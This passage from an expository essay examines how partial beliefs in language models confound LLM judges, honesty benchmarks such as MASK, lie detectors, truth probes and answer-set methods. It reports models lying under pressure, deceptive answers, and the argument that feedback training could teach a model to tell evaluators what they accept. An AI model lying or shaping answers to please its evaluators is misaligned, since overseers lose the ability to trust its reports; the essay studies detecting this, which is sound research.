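Picking the judge that agrees most with people's forced choices can select the wrong one. Suppose people find 20 of 100 replies toxic, 40 harmless and 40 arguable, and answer "no" to the arguable ones when asked whether they are toxic. One judge has exactly the same response sets as the people but answers "yes" to the arguable replies, so it agrees with them on only 60. Another judge finds nothing arguable and rates 20 replies toxic and 80 harmless, agreeing with people on all 100. If the developer then uses response sets to send every toxic or arguably toxic reply to a moderator, the first judge would find all 60 of them and the second only 20.

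Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using standard forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. A judge performed well if it made the same decisions as people about which replies to block, or gave a similar estimate of how common a property such as toxicity was.

The human response sets in this comparison are partly assumed, because the datasets contained only forced ratings from people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of values for the chance that a rater who chose "not toxic", for example, would also have accepted "toxic". In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, the best measure based on forced ratings did nearly as well as response sets until that chance reached 20% to 30%. How much harm forced ratings do in practice depends on how often real raters would accept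 more than one answer, which the experiments do not measure.

The differences between the judges are better established, because the researchers asked each model for both kinds of rating, ten times per item. When a judge rated a summary's fluency negatively, the chance that its response set also included the positive rating ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Developers who already have many forced ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate how raters choose when both answers are reasonable. With 100 items rated both ways, Guerdan and colleagues selected judges almost as good as those they selected with complete response sets. Response sets may take raters more effort and so be more expensive to collect.

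Raters can accept both answers for different reasons, which a response set doesn't record. One rater may know what a reply means but think that "toxic" has two fair readings. Another may not recognise a slang word, and so believe that the reply is either an insult or a compliment without knowing which. Both raters tick "yes" and "no", but only the second has a disjunctive belief, and looking up the word would help only that rater.

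How often a judge agrees with people is good evidence of its quality when only one rating is reasonable. When more than one is reasonable, it may only show whether the judge breaks ties the way people do.

Developers also lose information from judges that use a rating scale, because they usually record only the most likely rating. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and gives another reply 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 2. The recorded rating is 4 for both, although the averages are 4.4 and 3.2. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average consistently worked better than the most likely rating. But an average can hide a split view, like that of the film critic torn between 1 and 5, so a developer who wants to send such replies to a person has to keep the whole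 distribution.

### Contradictions without lies

An honesty test compares a model's statements when it has a reason to lie with its statements when it has none. If they differ, the tester may conclude that the model lied, but a model with a partial belief can contradict itself without lying.

Suppose a tester asks a model twice which planet Triton orbits, once neutrally and once under some kind of pressure. The model has the pair belief and ignores the pressure, and each time it picks Neptune or Uranus at random. It names different planets with probability

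1 − (1/2)² − (1/2)² = 1/2.

If a model gives each answer with the probability pᵢ that it assigns to that answer being correct, then two independent answers to the same question will contradict each other with probability 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ². This is 67% for the leaning belief and 75% for a model with no information.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by asking about the belief several times. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was {value}". A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the value. The testers also ask about the same proposition three times without any pressure. If the proposition has only two possible values, as with whether the rate was above 5%, they add two indirect questions. Another model reads all the replies and extracts the value that each one states or implies.

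MASK records "no belief" if the model's answers to neutral prompts are inconsistent or show that it doesn't know. It doesn't count these cases or evasive replies to the pressure prompt as lies. In the remaining cases, the model lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief.

This rule removes most accidental contradictions. A model with the pair belief gives three matching neutral answers with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. In half of those cases, it then names the other planet under pressure. A tester who applied the rule to the Triton question would therefore wrongly record a lie in 12.5% of attempts.

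| Belief | False lies with one neutral question | False lies if three neutral answers must match |
|---|---|---|
| Pair belief | 50% | 12.5% |
| Leaning belief | 67% | 7.4% |
| No information | 75% | 4.7% |

No belief produces more than 12.5% false lies under this rule if the model makes each choice independently. Requiring two more matching answers, as MASK does for two-valued propositions, would lower the figure for a 50–50 belief to 3.1%. Random guessing therefore cannot explain the benchmark's lie rates, which range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2 among the ten well-known models that Ren and colleagues list, all from early 2025 or before.

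Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labeled honest or lying. When they labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. An overseer can conclude from these results that the models often contradict their own stable answers under pressure, though any one recorded lie could be a mistake.

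Repeated questions give less protection if a model always breaks ties the same way, as with the fixed letters that Won and colleagues found. Such a model might answer "Neptune" to every neutral question while considering Uranus just as likely. If the pressure prompt then leads it to answer "Uranus", the test records a lie.

A model that thinks Uranus and Neptune are equally likely might answer "Uranus" because its user wants to hear it. Whether this is dishonest depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief in order to make someone accept it. The model does not believe that "Uranus" is false, so its answer may not be a lie under this definition. But an overseer might still object if the model always resolves its doubts in favor of what its user wants to hear.

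In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest agent as one that only gives answers it considers most likely, or tied for most likely, regardless of its intent. A model with the pair belief is honest whether it says Neptune or Uranus, and a model with no information is honest whatever planet it names. A model with the leaning belief is honest only if it says Neptune. If it picks its answers in proportion to their probabilities, it names another planet half the time and so counts as dishonest, even though it isn't trying to mislead anyone.

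Their definition also assumes forced choice, because an answer in their framework is one value of the variable in question. So even a model known to be honest in this sense would give an overseer only its best guess.

### Lies that a consistency check misses

The "no belief" category prevents models from being falsely accused of lying, but it can also cause a test to miss lies. Suppose a model with the pair belief answers the neutral questions with Neptune, Uranus and Neptune, then says Mars under pressure. It has ruled Mars out, so it is stating something it believes to be false. But because the neutral answers don't match, a test with MASK's rule records no belief and therefore no lie.

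A tester could instead compare the statement with every answer the model gave without pressure. If the model named only Neptune and Uranus in ten neutral replies, "Mars" looks like a lie and "Uranus" doesn't. An honest model with the pair belief would give an answer that wasn't among its ten neutral replies only 0.1% of the time. For the leaning belief, the figure is still 8%, because ten replies often leave out one of the less likely planets.

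Asking the model how likely its own statement is to be true needs fewer replies. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures a model's belief in a deceptive answer separately from its commitment to the answer, and reports the gap

Γ = c − b,

where c is the commitment and b the belief. It found that models can grow more confident in defending an answer that they still rate as unlikely to be true. For the Qwen and GLM models it tested, the gap also appeared on examples that did not ask them to say anything false, including some from MASK. On the Triton question, b would be about 0 for a model that said "Mars" against its belief and about 0.5 for one that had picked Uranus at random. This works only if the number itself is honest and reasonably accurate, which stated probabilities often are not.

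The "no belief" cases also affect comparisons between models, because MASK's honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of the examples and lies on half of those, or 25% of all examples. A larger model that has a consistent belief on 90% of the examples and lies on 40% of those lies on 36% of all examples. The larger model gets a lower honesty score, even though it lies less often when it has a belief.

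Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, so at least part of the correlation may exist because they have more beliefs to contradict. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem in some of their analyses by leaving out examples where the model has no belief.

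Other tests avoid partial beliefs by keeping only facts that the model plainly knows. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question from the model in its normal assistant role, and discards questions where its answer is wrong. A model with the pair belief would name the right planet all five times in only one of 32 attempts. The remaining questions cleanly test whether a lie detector works on facts the model knows well, but they give an overseer little reason to trust it on facts the model only half knows.

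MASK avoids the problem in one of its categories. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes examples whose system prompt privately states the facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else. The testers ask no belief questions in this category because they already know what the model has read.

Multiple-choice questions also cause trouble when more than one option is right. Liars' Bench, a collection of test cases for lie detectors, takes some from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. If a model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings and incorrectly under a harmful one, the benchmark labels the incorrect answer a lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) used another model to check the questions. That model flagged 20% as having a wrong answer key, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having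 no right answer.

An automated check of the transcripts in *Did you lie?* also disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. These checks can be wrong too, though manual spot-checks of the questions found a similar error rate. A question with two right answers is especially misleading in a lie detection test, because a model can switch from one to the other and be honest both times.

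*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. They flipped more often when the researchers paraphrased the question, sampled another answer or added noise to the model's activations. An unstable answer is therefore not enough to clear a model of deception. It may come from a partial belief or from a deception that the model fails to maintain, and an overseer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

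Training a model to be honest doesn't remove the need for such tests. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. A model could instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept, and it would behave exactly like an honest model until it was asked a question they would get wrong. That is one reason to look for beliefs inside the model instead of in its answers.

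### Probes that allow only true or false

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe works, an overseer can compare the model's output with what it represents internally, without asking it anything.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an influential method called contrast-consistent search. It needs no labels from people. The researchers turn each statement into a pair, with one version that affirms it and one that denies it. The probe gives these versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over many pairs of

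(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term, for confidence, is zero only if one of the probabilities is zero. Without it, a probe could assign probability 1/2 to everything and have zero loss.

But 1/2 is sometimes the right answer. If a model has the pair belief, an accurate probe should assign 1/2 each to "Triton orbits Neptune" and its denial. Its loss is then 1/4, the highest possible for two probabilities that add up to 1, whereas treating the statement as certainly true or certainly false would give a loss of zero. The formula also treats each statement separately, so a probe could assign probability 1 to both Neptune and Uranus, or 0 to all four planets, and still have a loss of zero.

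A simple probe cannot fit each statement independently, so it may still output some intermediate values. But training pushes its outputs away from those values, so an overseer who sees 0.95 has little reason to think that the model is 95% sure.

### A third class for missing support

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to three assumptions behind probes of this kind. Most probes treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line, so they must classify any statement that isn't true as false. They are usually trained or tested on labels that reflect what people know, although the model may never have learned the fact. A model whose training data never mentioned the city of Bissau has no basis for rejecting "The city of Bissau is in Congo", but the statement is still labelled false. Many probes also read only the last token of a sentence,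 which may be the full stop.

A score of 0.5 from a two-valued probe is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot read the model's activations.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore use three classes. If K is what the model learned in training, a statement φ is

- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ, and
- neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

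They do not assume that the support for a statement and the support for its negation add up to 1. A model may have little support for either.

Their method looks at every token in a sentence. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can make the sentence true or false. The researchers first train a classifier to find the tokens in each sentence that best separate one class from the others. They label the highest-scoring tokens as positive if they come from the decisive last part of the sentence, then train a second classifier on individual tokens with these labels. They do this separately for true, false and neither, and combine the results into three probabilities. A final calibration step lets the probe return more than one label when its prediction is uncertain.

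The researchers tested the method on 16 open models, using about 22,700 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Of these statements, 6,252 belong to the "neither" class. One example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names two invented places. Common probes gave no reliable direction for truth that carried over to other settings, and they sometimes did worse than simply asking the model. Inside the models, truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, and there was a third signal distinct from both.

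Because the names are invented, that third signal might represent that the model has no support for the statement, or only that the words are unfamiliar. Real but obscure cities would be a better test, because their names occur in ordinary text even if the model never learned where they are. The new probe also still learns from human labels, so a false statement about a city the model never learned about trains the probe to classify ignorance as "false".

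When the probe labels a statement "neither", an overseer can take that as a warning not to treat the statement as something the model believes or rejects. This is better than a probe that would have labeled the same statement "true" or "false", perhaps with high confidence.

### What "neither" still hides

Even a perfect three-class probe would merge different beliefs. Suppose both thresholds are 0.9 and the three Triton contestants are models. A probe that followed the definitions exactly would give these results:

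| Statement: "Triton orbits..." | Pair belief | Leaning belief | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Uranus | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Mars | False | Neither | Neither |
| Venus | False | Neither | Neither |
| Neptune or Uranus | True | Neither | Neither |

An overseer who probes only "Triton orbits Neptune" sees "neither" for all three. Probing the other planets reveals the two exclusions, and probing "Neptune or Uranus" reveals the disjunctive belief directly. The three datasets contain only simple statements and their negations, so they do not show whether the probe would work on a statement with "or".

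The table still does not show the leaning belief. A threshold of 0.8 would reveal it but also overstate it, as elimination scoring did, because the probe would label Uranus, Mars and Venus false while still labelling Neptune "neither".

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses the same probe to study how beliefs depend on each other. It treats "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended belief. In its example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The first two beliefs look equally strong, but the one about Oslo still has a plausible alternative.

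To measure this, Dies and colleagues take each belief P and pair it with every other statement x that the model does not disbelieve. They probe the sentence "Given x, P" and calculate

γ(P) = the share of these statements x for which P stays above the belief threshold.

If a belief survives 80 out of 100 such statements, its stability is 0.8. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicines.

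The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that were equally probable on their own, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). An overseer can therefore use this measure to help predict which answers are likely to change under pushback, which the probability of a single belief does not show.

It is less useful for finding exclusions. A list of thousands of statements about cities probably has very few about Oslo, so one rival that the model treats as possible would barely change the score for "Oslo is in Norway". Most of the drops must come from statements about other cities, which logically have no bearing on where Oslo is. Those drops may reflect how firmly the model represents the fact, or how well the probe reads sentences that begin with "Given". Checking the label of "Oslo is in Sweden"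 would be a simpler way to find out whether a model has ruled out Sweden, though a label of "neither" still wouldn't show whether the model treats Sweden as possible or has no information.

A statement can also be neither true nor false when all the facts are known. Suppose three of five patients improved after taking a drug. "The patients improved" isn't quite true, but "the patients didn't improve" isn't true either. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 100 situations like this one and offered them "True", "False" and "Neither". They left out "Unknown" because the prompt contains all the relevant facts.

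No model labelled both sentences "Neither" in more than 15% of the situations, and the average was 5%. The models labelled the positive sentence "Neither" 40% of the time but the negated one only 8%, and they labelled the negated one false in 84% of cases. They understood the situations well enough, since they were almost always right about "All the patients improved" and "Not all the patients improved".

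Explaining the rule in the prompt affected the models very differently. Yi-1.5 9B then answered "Neither" for both sentences in 56% of situations, while Llama 3.1 8B called both false in 99%. The expected answer is also debatable, because someone may reasonably read "the patients improved" as "all the patients improved" and call it false. In an earlier experiment that Nakshbandi and colleagues cite, 23 of 25 adults rejected both sentences when they could only accept or reject them.

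These results do not contradict the evidence for a third signal inside models. Nakshbandi and colleagues studied models' answers, and a model could represent a third state without choosing the word for it. All seven models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Researchers could run the three-class probe on the same sentences. If it labelled "The patients improved" as neither, the models would have a suitable internal state that their answers do not reflect. The probe would also be giving the same label to a case where the model has all the relevant facts and to a claim about a city absent from its training data.

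## Training and statistical methods that produce sets of answers

Overseers would need fewer probes if models listed every answer they still considered possible. Developers can train a model to write such an answer set, or evaluators can build one from the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Neither happens by default, because ordinary training favors committing to one answer.

### Why training rewards guessing

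Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in post-training it learns from rewards and examples to give better replies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces confident false statements, and that post-training fails to remove them because of how developers score models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains errors after pretraining by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will not reliably write true ones. For a model that fits its training data well, the paper proves that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly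 once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no mistakes.

At this stage, before there is pressure to commit to one answer, a model's answers can still reflect its uncertainty. If its training data left it split between Neptune and Uranus, it would name each planet about half the time.

Kalai and colleagues compare two models. Model A indicates when it is uncertain and never gives a false answer, while Model B is similar but always guesses. Model B does better under number-right scoring, so developers who choose between models by such scores will choose B. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Number-right scoring also gives no credit for partial answers. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so the answer "sometime in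 autumn" would correctly rule out about three quarters of the year, but it would earn no more than a wrong date.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such scoring, whatever the model believes. Of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

They then showed how this can discourage a useful fix. Four frontier models answered each factual question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell. Gemini 3 Pro's dropped from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the same fix raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. But this remedy still divides responses only into right answers, wrong answers and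 abstentions, a division that Kalai and colleagues call "deliberately simple". A model with the pair belief would still have to guess or abstain without reporting what it knows.

The incentive is more direct when developers use correctness as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. Suppose a model meets many questions on which it is split 60–40 between two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. If it gives the answers in those proportions, its average reward is

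0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

If a model always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.6. Training will therefore tend to eliminate the second answer, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right. Asking the model again will then no longer reveal the second answer.

Models would still make some false statements if scoring stopped rewarding guesses. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings pick up that preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Neither point is a reason to keep rewarding guesses.

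### Training a model to give three answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) changed the reward so that a model could earn credit for several answers in one reply. They give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A doctor may suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone without knowing which, and may order a blood count and a urine test to find out. A list of answers can therefore express a disjunctive belief that one of them is right, as with the diagnoses, or mean that all of them are right, as with the tests.

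In the main experiments, the model had to reason once and then write three different answers. Its reward was the number of correct answers, so on a question with only one correct answer, it earned 1 point if that answer appeared anywhere in the list.

A second version also asked for a confidence in each answer. With K answers, the reward was

R = Σᵢ zᵢ − (1/K) Σᵢ (qᵢ − zᵢ)²,

where zᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the model's confidence in it. The second term is a Brier penalty, so the model does best to report its true probabilities. If it does, an answer with probability p adds

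p − p(1 − p)/3

to the expected reward for a list of three. This amount rises with p, so the best reply lists the three likeliest answers. An answer that the model considers impossible adds nothing but also costs nothing, as long as its confidence is 0.

Puri and colleagues also define calibration for the set as a whole. If only one answer can be right, the set's confidence is the sum of the individual confidences. If several can be right, it is

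1 − Πᵢ (1 − qᵢ),

which is the probability that at least one is right if the answers are independent. Researchers can then compute the calibration error as they would for single answers, counting a set as right if it contains a correct answer.

One of their test cases is a 61-year-old man with a fever who is coughing up blood. The model gave 45% to pulmonary embolism, 35% to pneumonia and 20% to tuberculosis, so the set's confidence is

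1 − 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.71.

The answer key lists nine plausible conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. So the model's first answer was wrong, but its set contained two correct answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of task. To compare the methods, they drew three separate replies from the model trained to give one answer. The table shows the results without the confidence term.

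| Task | Correct answers, trained on one | Correct answers, trained on three | First answer right, trained on one | First answer right, trained on three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Trivia with evidence removed | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Coding | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The paper is unclear about what "correct answers" measures. The column heading defines it as the number in each set, but the formula divides by three, which would make it a share. The coding figures exceed 1, so they must be counts. The medical figure of 0.79 also seems to be a count, because a share that high would require the second and third diagnoses to be right about 98% of the time, when the first was right only 42% of the time. But an appendix reports that the medical figure falls from 0.78 to 0.62 as sets grow from two answers to five, which fits a share better.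 The improvement from 0.62 to 0.79 holds if both figures use the same measure, but its size is hard to interpret.

First-answer accuracy on medical cases seems to fall because the model is asked for three answers. When asked for three diagnoses, the model trained on single answers also got the first one right 42% of the time, and its figure for correct answers was 0.67. Training therefore added correct alternatives without lowering first-answer accuracy any further. One reply with three diagnoses also took 43% fewer tokens than three separate replies.

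Only the trivia task tests a disjunctive belief about a single truth. A medical case can have many correct diagnoses, and different programs can solve the same coding task. Each trivia question had one right answer, and the researchers had removed some or all of the paragraphs needed to find it. On this task, the gain was 10 points, and fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer.

Adding the confidence term reduced the set-level calibration error from 0.13 to 0.02 on medical cases and from 0.44 to 0.26 on coding, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on trivia. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the format allowed lower totals. On a question with one right answer, that amounts to ruling out every answer not on the list, and more than 70% of the time the right answer was among those ruled out.

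A fixed list of three is also a forced format. On the Triton question, a contestant who believes the answer is Neptune or Uranus has to add Mars or Venus, and a contestant with no information has to leave out one planet that might be right. A reader cannot tell which planets the first contestant has ruled out unless the list includes confidences. The contestant can then report 1/2 for Neptune, 1/2 for Uranus and 0 for Mars, which also implies 0 for Venus. The model has no separate way to state an exclusion, and a shorter list never increases the reward.

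### Building a set from probabilities

Conformal prediction produces sets of varying size without retraining the model. An evaluator starts with m held-out questions whose answers are known and looks up the probability p that the model gave to each right answer. The score for each question is 1 − p, so a high score means that the right answer surprised the model. The evaluator then chooses an acceptable miss rate α and uses the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where

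k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new question, the set contains every option whose own value of 1 − p is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 to the right answers on nine held-out questions. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For sets that contain the right answer 80% of the time, α is 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the evaluator keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

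This works because the score of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, including its own. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the original nine. The held-out and new questions must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but the model's probabilities need not be accurate.

If the three Triton contestants all had this record, the evaluator would return "Neptune or Uranus" for the pair belief and "Neptune" for the leaning belief. The contestant with no information would get an empty set, because no planet reaches 0.30. At a target of 90%, the threshold is the ninth score, and every option with a probability of at least 0.10 stays in the set. The set for the pair belief is unchanged, but the other two contestants both get the full list.

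*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tests the method on two open models with about 7 billion parameters, using 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions, most with four options. Mariya first applied temperature scaling, which makes overconfident probabilities more even, and then repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the questions. At a target of 90%, the sets contained the right answer 90.0% to 90.5% of the time.

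| Model and language | Accuracy with one answer | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56% | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

A random set would have to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so the Arabic sets from Jais were hardly better than chance. Qwen's English sets were more useful, and lowering the coverage target to 80% reduced them to 46% of the options. The differences between languages may have other causes, because the two exams covered different subjects at different levels.

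The 90% guarantee is an average over questions, so it does not give each set a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Sets that include every option always contain it, which raises the average. Without them, about 87% of Qwen's English sets and 84% of its Arabic sets contained the right answer. Only these remaining sets exclude any options, so a reader who relied on the exclusions would be wrong more often than the 10% target suggests. Qwen's one-option sets were right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. Coverage also varied by subject, falling to 81% for microbiology in English and 78% for surgery in Arabic, though both groups of questions were small.

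The study also shows that a conformal set can differ greatly from the model's own probabilities. Before temperature scaling, Qwen gave one option a probability above 99% on 68.9% of the English questions, but was right on only 65.6% of those. Conformal sets built from these same probabilities still reached 90% coverage, with an average of 2.5 options. The evaluator had put back options that the model's probabilities had practically ruled out, because the model's record showed that these exclusions were unreliable.

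### When there is no list of options

For an open-ended question, an evaluator can sample several replies and select from them. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drew 20 replies per question from five open models. The replies generally included an acceptable answer more often than the model's most likely reply was acceptable. A model may therefore have information about the right answer even when its most likely reply is wrong.

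No selection method can recover an answer that never appeared in the sample. Li and colleagues use held-out questions to estimate how often the sample contains no acceptable answer, and call the result the minimum risk level. If 12% of questions have no acceptable answer among the 20 replies, an evaluator cannot promise coverage above 88%. Larger samples lowered the minimum risk level, but each increase helped less than the one before.

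Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, separate the two ways a set can fail. Either the sample contains no acceptable answer, or the selection step discards every acceptable one. If f is the probability of the first failure and α the probability of the second when the sample does contain one, the total is

f + α(1 − f).

With five samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, f was 17.8%. Even if the selection step failed only 10% of the time, the final set would miss the answer on 26% of questions. With 20 samples, f was 10.7%, and for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama it was 4.5%.

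These figures, and what a promise of 90% coverage means, depend on which answers count as acceptable. For these figures, Hu and colleagues required the sampled answer and the reference answer to imply each other. When they used a looser test, accepting any answer that a program rated sufficiently similar, f with five samples from the smaller model ranged from 1.1% to 13.5%, depending on the cut-off. Their guarantee also needs an assumption beyond ordinary exchangeability, because they set the threshold using the known correct answers to held-out questions but apply it to answers sampled from the model.

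An answer's absence from the sample is also poor evidence that the model gives it no chance. If a model gives a planet a 5% chance, that planet will be missing from 20 independent replies 36% of the time. Training that rewards only one correct answer may make this worse. Puri and colleagues drew 30 replies to one medical question from a model trained that way and got only three different diagnoses.

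### Two kinds of answer set

Both methods can produce "Neptune or Uranus", but they treat the other contestants differently. The conformal rows use the nine-question record from the example above.

| Method | Pair belief | Leaning belief | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | Neptune, Uranus and one other | Neptune and any two others | Any three |
| Three answers with confidences | 1/2, 1/2 and 0 | 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/4 each |
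| Conformal set, 80% target | Neptune, Uranus | Neptune | Empty |
| Conformal set, 90% target | Neptune, Uranus | All four | All four |

One advantage of a set that the model writes, as evidence of belief, is that it is the model's own assertion. An overseer can ask follow-up questions to check whether the model also rejects the answers it left out. But if the format requires three answers, the model may have included the third only to comply. A conformal set is the evaluator's statement about the model's past reliability, so the probabilities used to build it are better evidence of what the model believes than the set itself.

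Stated confidences help separate real candidates from padding if they are stable. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model trained with the single-answer version of the confidence reward. The model gave different confidences to replies that expressed the same answer in different words, so its stated confidence may reflect the wording of a reply as well as the belief behind it.

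Yu and colleagues instead train the distribution of answers a model gives when asked repeatedly. They reward correctness, and they give a further reward to right answers that agree with the model's other replies and to wrong answers that disagree with them. They then use the level of agreement among the replies as the model's confidence. For the Llama model, this reduced the average calibration error over four sets of questions from 0.173 to 0.108.

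This makes agreement more useful for detecting errors, but it could make the replies a less accurate record of what the model had ruled out. Suppose a model with the pair belief answers "Uranus" in half its replies. These wrong answers agree, so they would get a higher reward if some of them said "Mars" or "Venus" instead, even though the model had good reason to exclude those planets. Yu and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

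Conformal prediction is useful in practice mainly because of its guarantee. It also needs no training, and users can see from a large set that the model is uncertain. However, evaluators need held-out questions that resemble the ones users will ask, and the guarantee may fail if users' questions change. A model trained to produce sets of answers comes with no guarantee, but it can give a doctor specific alternatives in a single reply, including ones that were not among any listed options.

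Evaluators could also combine the methods by applying a conformal threshold to the confidences in a trained set, removing low-confidence answers and returning the one, two or three that remain. Because this only removes answers, the final set could not include the correct one more often than the original three did, so on the trivia questions it would still miss more than 70% of the time.
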